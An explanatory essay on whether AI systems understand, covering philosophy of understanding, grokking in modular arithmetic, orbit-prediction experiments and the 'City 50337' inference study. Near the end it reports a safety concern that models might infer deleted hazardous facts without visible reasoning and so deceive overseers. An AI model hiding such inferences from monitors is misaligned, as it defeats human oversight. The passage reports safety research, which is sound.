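# Whether AI systems can understand by forming new hypotheses, and how that differs from recombining training data

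## What is meant by understanding, a new hypothesis and recombination

A large language model is a computer program that has learned the patterns of human writing from a very large collection of text and produces new text in reply to what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, do research. Philosophers have long asked whether such programs can understand what they read and write. The question has become practical because scientists now want to know whether a model can produce an idea of its own or can only rearrange what was in its training data.

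Mitchell (2023) surveyed a polarised debate in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, written for the journal *Science*. Some researchers thought the models matched each query to statistical associations among words and retrieved something roughly suitable. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said by contrast that a network which learns to predict text learns a compressed model of the world that the text describes. The question remains open. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and calls AI a form of "alien intelligence". Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, allows that one could perhaps credit AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with understanding how proteins fold.

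People mean different things by "understanding". In the demanding sense that matters for discovery, it has three parts. Comprehension is grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another, which a person or system shows by correctly answering questions about changed or unfamiliar situations. Hypothesis generation is proposing an explanation or claim that the available evidence does not already settle. Hypothesis testing is seeking evidence, or some other check, that could show the hypothesis is false, and revising the hypothesis based on the result. This definition does not require consciousness.

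Suppose a woman finds a damp patch on her bedroom ceiling. She knows that above it are a shower, its drain and supply pipes and, higher up, the roof. She understands the arrangement if she can work out what would follow from a change in it, for instance that a leaking roof would make the patch spread after rain. But the patch spreads in dry weeks and shrinks when the family goes on holiday, which puzzles her until she thinks of the drain, since nobody showers while they are away. Her idea that the drain is leaking is a hypothesis, because the evidence fits it but doesn't establish it. She tests it by keeping everyone out of the shower for a fortnight, and the patch keeps spreading, so the drain is not the cause. Then she remembers that the family also shuts off the water at the mains before every holiday, and she suspects the supply pipe, which is under pressure day and night. She tests this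 by closing every tap and watching the water meter. The dial would stay still if the pipe were sound, but it slowly turns.

### Comprehension and how to measure it

Philosophers who write about understanding have mostly meant comprehension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing about why, whereas understanding involves grasping connections. On one influential view, these connections form a network of dependence relations, including causal ones. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how changing one part will affect the others, if at all. The philosopher Stephen Grimm compares this to having a map with adjustable values, on which a person can mentally change one variable and trace the effects on the rest.

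Hearing the right answer is not enough for understanding. Duncan Pritchard points out that someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows the cause but will still ask how it works. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues more generally that one must grasp a correct explanation, not just possess it, and that grasping is roughly the ability to recognise instances of the things that figure in it. The same applies to language models, whose training text is full of correct explanations. A model that reproduces one has shown that it possesses the explanation, but not yet that it grasps it.

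Some philosophers doubt that understanding requires any special mental power. Emily Sullivan notes that knowledge also requires ability, since a driver who knows that the light is red would have noticed if it had been green. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities used in understanding "especially unspecial" and says scientists ordinarily use them to test explanations and discard the poor ones. If Khalifa is right, understanding and hypothesis testing are more closely related than a three-part definition suggests.

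*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Gonzalez Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring understanding in both people and machines by what they can do rather than by what goes on inside them, much as teachers examine students. On this account, understanding comes in degrees and can be tested with three kinds of question. What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron, and answering them correctly is necessary for understanding but far from sufficient. Why-questions ask for an explanation, and an examiner can make them hard to answer from memory by choosing an unusual contrast, such as why one patient got better with a treatment when another did not. What-if questions ask what would happen under other conditions. For a weight on a spring, the examiner might ask how the period changes with a stiffer spring, or what happens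 if the spring breaks, which the model of the spring does not cover.

Almost all of the framework concerns comprehension. It comes close to addressing new hypotheses in one place, where Gonzalez Barman and colleagues suggest that scientists write what-if questions that nobody can yet answer, record a machine's answers, and score them once research has confirmed or refuted them. Even then, people choose the questions and test the answers.

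Another definition comes from Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, who argue in *About Understanding* that an agent understands a thing to the degree that its models of the thing are complete and accurate. They test this by whether the agent can predict the thing, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it, and they consider prediction the crudest evidence because correlations can be enough for it. In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) characterise understanding by how well a subject turns relevant inputs into outputs that some verifier finds satisfactory. They warn that pessimists about language models can set a standard so high that some humans and animals would fail it. Stuart sets a stricter standard in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, where practical understanding consists of skills that the agent is responsible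 for having. In science, the development of those skills must also deserve praise, and on his account no current or near-future algorithm qualifies.

The warning about a high bar applies to the three-part definition. A nurse may understand perfectly well how a drip works without ever proposing a new hypothesis about it. It therefore seems best to treat the parts as separate abilities and to ask which of them an AI system has shown, and in what subject.

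### Where hypotheses come from and what tests do

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word abduction for the step from something puzzling to a hypothesis that would explain it. In his schema, someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The householder reasons this way when she gets from the holidays to the drain. Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*). In his account, deduction is then used to derive testable consequences from the hypothesis, and induction to judge it by how many of them hold.

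Peirce's schema gives a reason for taking a hypothesis seriously but doesn't explain how anyone comes up with it. Harry Frankfurt observed in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the schema's second step, so whoever uses the schema must have thought of it beforehand. Abduction might instead be a filter that picks out, from the hypotheses someone already has, the few that deserve a test. Frankfurt rejected this reading too, because there may be infinitely many hypotheses that account for any given fact. Igor Douven, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, answers that a hypothesis may entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and that only a handful may give a satisfactory explanation. The difference between inventing and filtering hypotheses matters for machines because a system could do one well and the other badly. Some critics hold that language models cannot perform abduction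 at all.

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, emphasized what happens after a hypothesis is formed. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) and earlier work, he held that scientists make guesses and then try to prove them wrong. One failed prediction can overturn a general law, but no number of successful ones can establish it, so a good conjecture rules out a great deal. The householder's last test meets this standard because she would have had to give up the supply pipe hypothesis if the dial had stood still. In practice, refutation is seldom so clean. A jammed meter gives the same reading as a sound pipe, so the investigator has to decide whether to doubt the hypothesis or the instrument.

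Popper did not much care where conjectures came from, whether dreams, accidents or analogies, and he denied that there was a logic of having ideas. On this view, forming a hypothesis by recombining old material does not count against a machine, as long as the hypothesis could fail a test and somebody carries out that test. The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, sets further requirements for a good explanation.

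### What "only recombination" can mean

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden counts the comparison as creative even though Shakespeare made it four centuries ago. She adds that one might hesitate to do so if an adult had steered the conversation and mentioned one or more of the key ideas, a qualification that bears directly on AI.

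Boden also distinguishes three ways a new idea can arise. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration works within an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting, and finds things its rules already allowed. She thinks most of what even the greatest scientists do is exploration. Transformation changes the rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were basically strings of carbon atoms, and Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop that assumption to propose that benzene was a ring. Boden (2009) gives the Harvey and Kekulé examples in *Computer Models of Creativity*, where she concedes that the border between exploration and transformation is a matter of judgement, because even a trivial change of rule makes something new possible.

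At that time Boden considered combination the hardest of the three for a computer. Any program can put two ideas together, but finding pairs worth combining takes a rich store of knowledge, which no AI system then had. Language models have removed much of that obstacle, but valuable combinations must still be distinguished from worthless ones.

The complaint that a system "only recombines" can mean several things, some of which don't count against the system. Every English sentence recombines old words, and every proof recombines old symbols. Harvey combined two familiar things, the heart and the pump, into a hypothesis that anatomists could check. Kekulé's proposal also combined familiar things, carbon and rings. If all of this counts as recombination, so does most of human science. The complaint has force only if it means that a system never goes beyond what its training data already settled,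 and outputs only stored passages, paraphrases, or blends whose correctness the data already guaranteed. That is a factual claim about particular outputs that people can investigate.

### How language models are trained

A model begins to acquire its abilities in pretraining. Developers break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the model repeatedly predict the next one. Mitchell puts the amount of text at trillions of tokens. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct tokens more probable. To the extent that the model learns facts and rules of grammar, it does so because they help with prediction, not because anyone writes them in.

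Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces many answers to the same problem, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights towards the kind of answer that scored well. In mathematics and programming the scoring can be automatic, since a computer can check whether a proof is valid or code works. This training can strengthen a successful method even if no human text contained it, so "trained on human writing" describes only part of a current model's training.

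Developers also use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps. The model writes an instruction, such as a search query or code. Other software executes it and returns the result to the model as further input. An agent can therefore run a test and detect that it failed, which a model that replies once without tools cannot do. It can also find the answer to its problem on a web page.

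A correct answer may come from a stored example or from a learned rule. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the multiplication table, which one person knows from memory, another works out by an algorithm and a third looks up in notes. A model that had only stored the products up to 12 × 12 could not answer 13 × 14 as a model that had learned the procedure would. Researchers look for the difference by withholding some examples from training and by examining the network's internal workings. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses studies of those workings to rank understanding in three tiers. At the lowest, a model forms a concept that links the many appearances of one thing. Above that, it learns how facts about the world are connected and keeps track of changes. At the top, it stops relying on memorised facts and acquires a compact "circuit", a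 piece of internal machinery that connects the facts. The same model can have a rule for one subject and only stored examples for another.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

Some philosophers and linguists deny that such systems understand anything. In the most famous denial, *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a computer program is never by itself enough for intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. In his thought experiment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts it, Searle sits alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the instructions, matching characters by shape, and passes out correct answers without understanding a word. A computer running the same program has nothing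 that he lacks, so he concludes that it does not understand Chinese either.

The most common reply is that the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, instructions and notes does. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and notes, do all the work in his head, leave the room, and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy maintained that, if certain other conditions hold, the process in the man's head understands Chinese although the man does not. The philosopher David Cole later asked what the room would reply to "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not be Searle's own, so his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about whatever mind, if any, they belong to. Searle's own requirement in *Minds, Brains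 and Programs* was physical, in that the only machines that can think are brains and machines with equivalent causal powers.

Searle uses the Chinese room to argue that correct answers don't establish comprehension. He stipulates that the room's answers are correct, and his reasoning would be the same if the slips of paper carried a new theory of the tides and a plan for testing it. His argument therefore doesn't show that a system can't generate and test hypotheses. A reader who finds it convincing can replace "comprehends" with "behaves as if it comprehended", and the factual questions about discovery stay the same.

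Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. Experience could contradict this claim. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies from statistical patterns, and eventually takes the place of one speaker. It manages small talk, and when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected words with things. Bender and Koller say it lacks "a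 means of hypothesizing and testing" the intentions behind the words.

This denial applies to the whole definition. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus would fail to understand unfamiliar situations because it never had a chance to form and check hypotheses about what the speakers meant. That prediction has held up poorly. When asked how to fend off a bear with sticks, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You’re not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give sensible advice. This does not fully refute their argument, which covers only systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller accept that photographs, labelled examples or even the tests that programmers store alongside their code could supply part of the missing connection between form and meaning. Reinforcement learning and work as an agent supply more of it, because the model's outputs then have results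 that can correct it.

They also reasoned that an octopus with no grasp of meaning could pass for a person indefinitely only by memorising infinitely many pairs of remark and reply. That overlooks the possibility of learning a rule. Mitchell describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 20 million sequences of randomly chosen legal moves in the board game Othello, given only as labels such as F5 and F6, without the rules or a board. The network then predicted legal moves in sequences it had never seen. The researchers could tell from the activity inside the network which squares held a black piece, a white piece or none, and by altering that activity they showed that the network was using this picture of the board to make its predictions. Mitchell calls the result a proof of principle. A person's model of Othello would also include the rules, support reasoning about strategy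 and adapt to new versions of the game. The experiment also differs from the octopus's situation because a list of Othello moves fixes the position on the board completely, while a telegraph conversation leaves out most of the island.

### The three questions

When somebody reports that an AI system has found something new, three questions separate the possibilities.

1. Was the idea absent from what the system had been given? This includes the training data, the user's instructions and any documents that the system retrieved along the way. If the answer to a test, or material that gives it away, was somewhere among them, researchers speak of contamination. An idea can pass this question and still be old news to the world, like the girl's remark about sleep.

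2. Did the idea go beyond what that material settled? The product of 13 and 14 may be missing from everything a model has seen, but the rules of multiplication settle it. The householder's observations did not settle whether the drain or the supply pipe was leaking.

3. Who tested it? The system may have done so itself, or another program, or people, and it matters whether the test could have come out against the idea and whether anyone revised the idea when it did. A system that offers a hundred hypotheses and leaves scientists to find the one that holds has done the guessing and left them the fortnight without showers.

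## Experiments in which the training data are fully known

It is hard to check whether an idea was absent from a commercial language model's training data, because developers seldom publish the data and a search for a phrase would miss paraphrases. Some researchers therefore create the training data themselves. They know every example, so if the trained model has learned a rule or fact that no example stated, it must have generalised. These experiments are small and artificial, and they do not show how often a large model does the same thing. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that models only store and rearrange their training data.

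### Addition modulo 113

The clearest counterexample comes from addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 70 + 60 = 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a random 30% of the table and kept back the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same split, gives the counts as about 3,830 sums for training and 8,939 for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicated that 14 comes after 13, or that the labels stood for numbers.

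The network first memorised the training sums. It soon got all of them right, but its score on the withheld sums stayed low, and at that stage it could fairly be called a lookup table. The researchers kept training it on the same examples, and after about 10,000 passes through them its score on the withheld sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking, which Power and colleagues had first reported in 2022.

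Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the network's weights how it was doing the sums. It had arranged the numbers around several circles, so that on each circle a number became an angle and adding a number became a turn. A full turn leads back to the start, just as the clock wraps around. On the circle with frequency *k*, the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around *k* times, and the number *n* sits at an angle of 360° × *kn*/113. The network they studied most closely relied on five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

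Take 70 + 60 on the circle with frequency 14, where each step is 44.6°. Leaving out full turns, 70 sits at 242.1° and 60 at 156.1°. Together they make 398.2°, which is 38.2° past a full turn, and 38.2° is where 17 sits. The network doesn't add the angles directly. It represents each by its sine and cosine and combines these with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

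For these two angles, the right-hand side is (−0.47)(−0.91) − (−0.88)(0.41), or about 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine.

To pick an answer, the network scores each candidate *c* from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum, which is 1 for a perfect match and lower for anything else. A single circle is not enough. On the circle with frequency 14, eight steps make 356.8°, almost a full turn, so the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a circle with a high frequency separates neighbouring numbers sharply, but its score peaks in several places. Adding up the scores from all five circles solves the problem. The table shows these totals for three candidates, giving every circle equal weight, although the network's own weights differ somewhat.

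| Candidate answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Researchers could easily see such a pattern in a network that worked some other way, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by deleting frequencies. Deleting the five key frequencies left the network doing no better than chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. They also found that the network built the circle method gradually, while its memorised answers were still in place. Its score on withheld sums jumped only later, as training removed those answers. Training removed them through weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which penalises thousands of separately stored answers more than one compact method.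 Without a penalty of this kind, the score never jumped.

So a network can start with stored examples and end with a rule. In a modest sense, the rule went beyond what the examples settled, since a table could follow the clock rule in all 3,830 training sums and depart from it elsewhere. But the network never compared the clock rule with a rival or looked for a sum that might expose a mistake. The researchers tested the rule, using sums they had kept back. The network also couldn't describe its method, which people had to work out from its weights, and every sum it can be given comes from the same closed table.

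Later work has found the same behaviour in other networks, as well as some different methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating model that had to produce a picture of the answer also generalised late and used trigonometric identities. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a network that multiplies modulo 113 turns the problem into addition, as a slide rule does. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so multiplying them only requires adding the exponents 2 and 3. The product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. Earlier analysts missed this because they looked for the circles that suit addition and saw no clear pattern. Even for addition, networks do not all learn the same method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong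 and colleagues found some networks that used a method they called "pizza" instead of the "clock" method, and some that ran several methods in parallel.

### Planetary orbits

A network that finds the one simple rule of modular addition gets every answer right. In physics, however, it is possible to predict very well without knowing the underlying law. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions with great precision, but they didn't explain why planets move that way and were no use for anything except orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits would also have learned Newton's law.

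They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded where the planets were at regular intervals, either a week or six months apart. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It did this extremely well, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had never seen. (R² measures how closely predictions match the truth, and 1 is perfect.)

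The transformer outputs only positions, so Vafa and colleagues could not ask it about gravity. They reasoned that a learner's assumptions show in how it extrapolates from very little information. A physicist describes the state of a solar system at a given moment by the masses of the bodies and their relative positions and velocities, and expects two systems that match in all of these to match in everything else that mechanics covers. The researchers therefore created 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of those quantities. They fine-tuned the transformer on each dataset, training it a little further, and then looked at its predictions for other orbits. Unlike a physicist, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

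Then they tried gravity itself. According to Newton, the force between the sun and a planet is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), so the distance between the bodies made no difference. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly yielded Newton's law every time.

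If these results are right, the transformer predicted orbits without understanding them. It had learned shortcuts that were good enough to predict the next position but did not carry over to a new question about the same planets. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, which complicates the earlier finding that a network kept track of the board. They fine-tuned networks trained on Othello games to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seem to have kept little more of the board than they needed to predict a legal move.

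Two groups have since re-examined the orbit experiment, and they disagree about what went wrong. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the transformer had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together in space. It learned this only partly. Liu and colleagues found that a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds in the released model's representation of the bins. A model that doesn't accurately represent how far apart two bodies are is unlikely to learn a force that depends on distance.

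Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, but small errors piled up from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the model to recover from errors. The model then predicted well but still didn't represent gravity precisely. With a memory of 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. It was fitting a curve to the past positions and continuing it, as Kepler would have.

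What finally produced Newton was a shorter memory. When Liu and colleagues allowed the model to use only the two latest positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the figure for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The reason is easy to see in the physics. Over a short interval Δ*t*, a planet's next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. Gravity supplies the acceleration that bends the path, so a model that is given only two positions has to compute the pull of gravity to predict the next one correctly.

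The model's Newtonian solution depended partly on its designers' knowledge of physics. They limited its memory to two positions because they already knew that Newtonian motion depends on nothing earlier. The assumption that nature works locally is much weaker than the law of gravitation, but it came from people. Training for accurate prediction also did not favor Newton's law, since the Keplerian version with the long memory predicted orbits more accurately. Every sun in the simulation had the same pull, so the model could not learn from the data how gravity depends on mass. The model also never wrote down an equation. Liu and colleagues found the force inside it because they knew what to look for, and they say that a fully autonomous "AI physicist" would need some further mechanism to extract laws from the network.

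Building in more physics makes the task easier. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who built Newton's laws of motion into a network that then recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data.

The other group, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), argues in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the original model may have learned more than the test revealed, because fine-tuning changes what it is supposed to measure. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the network discard quantities that vary along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. They propose freezing the network and training only a linear formula to read quantities off its internal activity. With that method they found the inverse-square pattern of gravity, with a correlation above 0.90, in conditions outside the range of the training data.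 After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

This is a serious objection, but a successful readout shows only that the information is somewhere in the network, which may not use it. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) looked for the energy of a swinging pendulum inside networks that predict video, and found quantities that correlated with it at up to 0.908 in networks that had never been trained. The pendulum's position and speed pass through even a random network in scrambled form, and a flexible enough formula can unscramble them.

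Bao therefore used a harder test. Without using any information about energy, he searched for any quantity that a trained network's own predictions kept constant from one step to the next. Three networks trained on a frictionless pendulum, which conserves energy, each yielded a quantity that correlated with energy at about 0.97. Three trained on a pendulum that gradually loses energy yielded nothing comparable. But when the first three predicted a long stretch of video without receiving new frames, the quantity drifted. Resetting it to its starting value at every step reduced their errors by about 3%, whereas forcing them to preserve a random quantity usually made the errors much larger. In one of the three networks, however, several random constraints helped even more than the real one, and Bao doesn't know why. Still, it seems that a network can learn a law of physics and then break it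 in its own predictions.

The orbit dispute might have a similar resolution. The transformer could have contained the ingredients of Newton's law, as Internò and colleagues maintain, without using them on a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested. Understanding shows in how a system handles changed situations, so whether the model uses the ingredients matters more than whether it contains them. Results from larger models are mixed. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video generators and found that they learn to reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees".

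### A city inferred from distances

The models in these experiments learned from scratch and could output only numbers, positions or images. A language model can put what it has learned into words, which allows a more direct test. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released in 2022, on thousands of statements about the distance between a known city and a place called "City 50337". One of them gave the distance to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but this was not in any of the statements. The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there.

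Anyone with a globe could find the city from a few distances. The first places it on a circle around Sydney, the second narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and the third usually determines which point is right. The model's task was harder because each statement appeared separately in training, where it changed the weights slightly, and none appeared in the prompt with the questions. The model also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

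Treutlein and colleagues tried to rule out easy solutions. They used five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and replaced each name with a random number. They included only distances to places at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't identify a city from a nearby place such as Brussels, and added noise so that the distances would not match figures the model had memorised. They trained ten copies of the model on about 25,000 statements each. When asked to name the city, the models were right 56% of the time on average. When asked about local food, they assigned a 57% probability to the correct answer, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

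The paper includes four other tasks:

- For the coins task, the model saw the results of individual tosses and had to work out how biased each coin was. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so no small group of examples gave the answer away. The models' stated probabilities were not very accurate, but they leaned the right way in 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and in all eight versions of the stronger GPT-4.
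- For the functions task, the model saw inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names, such as one that adds 14. It could then write a definition of most of the simple ones in computer code and run them backwards, although it had only ever seen them run forwards. It even managed functions such as "add 883", which it is unlikely to have met often.
- A harder version mixed two functions together and gave them no names at all. The model had to pick out which two of five possible functions had generated the data. It beat the baseline but was usually wrong.
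- The parity task hid the values of variables that could be 0 or 1 and showed only whether sums of several of them were odd or even. GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct values.

Performance was uneven. The models struggled to define functions that combined multiplication with addition, and they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when combining two functions they had learned. In the city task, they predicted distances to faraway places with an average error of 283 km but did worse on nearby places, which had not appeared in training. GPT-4 generally outperformed GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability may increase with model size. Treutlein and colleagues could not be sure, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models differed.

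To check whether the models had drawn the conclusion during training, the researchers put up to 200 of the same statements directly into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which essentially failed at the cities, the coins and the parities. This makes it unlikely that the trained models were recalling examples and solving the puzzle on the spot. It doesn't show that training is a better way to learn in general, since the researchers did not let the prompted model reason step by step and the prompt could hold only a fraction of the training examples.

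The researchers knew all of the fine-tuning data but not what GPT-3.5 had read in pretraining. However, the name City 50337 was random, so its link to Paris could not have been in the pretraining text and was new to the model. The distances and ordinary geography were enough to settle the answer, so the model had not gone beyond its evidence. Drawing a conclusion that nobody had written down is more than joining stored passages, but it is less than the householder's guess about the drain, which could have been wrong even if everything she had observed was right. No model checked its answer against the distances, either.

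Betley and colleagues (2025) later found that models can describe a behaviour they have been trained to display, even though no training example describes it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes both this and the city result as induction, which means finding what a set of observations has in common. It distinguishes induction from abduction, in which a model uses facts learned earlier in training to explain examples it encounters later. The paper uses abduction to explain a puzzling earlier finding that models trained on both reliable and unreliable sources go on to absorb more from the reliable ones. On this account, the model in effect arrives at the hypothesis that a source is reliable, because that would explain why later examples agree with it. If so, something like Peirce's step from a puzzle to an explanation can happen during training, although the candidate explanations here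 are few and simple.

Treutlein and colleagues ran their experiment partly because of a safety concern. Developers can delete dangerous facts from a model's training data to keep it from helping with, say, the production of a pathogen. But clues to a deleted fact may survive in thousands of harmless documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. If a model can work out that City 50337 is Paris, it might also work out the missing fact. It could do so without writing down its reasoning, so people who monitor what it writes would not see it happen. Treutlein and colleagues connect this with the worry that a model with bad aims could deceive its overseers by using knowledge they don't know it has.

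They also thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage anything of the kind. Each mystery city had about 5,000 training examples, all relevant and similar in form, whereas clues to a real hazard would be sparse and buried in irrelevant text. Even so, deletion offers weaker protection than it appears to. After developers delete every explicit statement of a fact, a model may still be able to infer it from what remains, and models have become much better at inference since GPT-3.5. The protection is strongest when the remaining documents don't contain enough evidence to establish the fact. A model could then at best guess, and somebody would have to do an experiment to check the guess.

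### Demski and Wyeth on whether models had found anything new

In early 2025 the city experiment came up in a debate about whether language models had contributed anything new to science. Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, had written on the forum LessWrong that language models "have never done anything important". He argued that despite all they had memorised, they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in science. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski doubted that there were none and asked readers for counterexamples.

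Demski reported a secondhand example in which a chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and had found no help online. A language model offered a plausible explanation of the failure and suggested a change to the set-up, which fixed the problem. The suggestion seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had picked it up from some web page, but he kept searching and never found one. Demski drew the weak conclusion that the model had learned enough about cause and effect in chemistry to reach an idea missing from its data. He cited the city experiment as evidence that models can build this kind of knowledge from scattered information, but conceded that the experiment was artificial because people already knew all the answers.

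Unlike the experiments, the chemist's story involves a real problem and a laboratory test. But it is less convincing, because a fruitless search doesn't establish that an idea is absent from a model's training text. Even if the idea was absent, it may have followed from well-known chemistry, much as the city's identity followed from the distances.

Demski and Wyeth also set different requirements for an example. Demski asked for an insight, even a small one, that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and was seemingly not available anywhere else. Wyeth accepted that models could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods, but he required "conceptual knowledge production". He said that finding a fault in unpublished code would not count, but that proving any open conjecture in mathematics would, provided that nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose.

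One commenter tested this standard with a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. Language models had suggested an interesting conjecture for it and found a more elegant proof than the authors' own, but they had also produced many wrong proofs, and the authors had picked out the good one. The commenter thought it unfair to give people all the credit, because mathematicians also think up five half-baked ideas and throw away four, and here the model had come up with the ideas for people to sort through. The commenter warned that if observers credit only the people until a machine can do everything alone, its arrival will look like a sudden leap that nobody could have foreseen. Wyeth replied that the example had shifted his view slightly, but that people had proved the result first and it might not have been new. He said he would find it pretty convincing if mathematicians who worked with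 language models began to outcompete those who worked alone.

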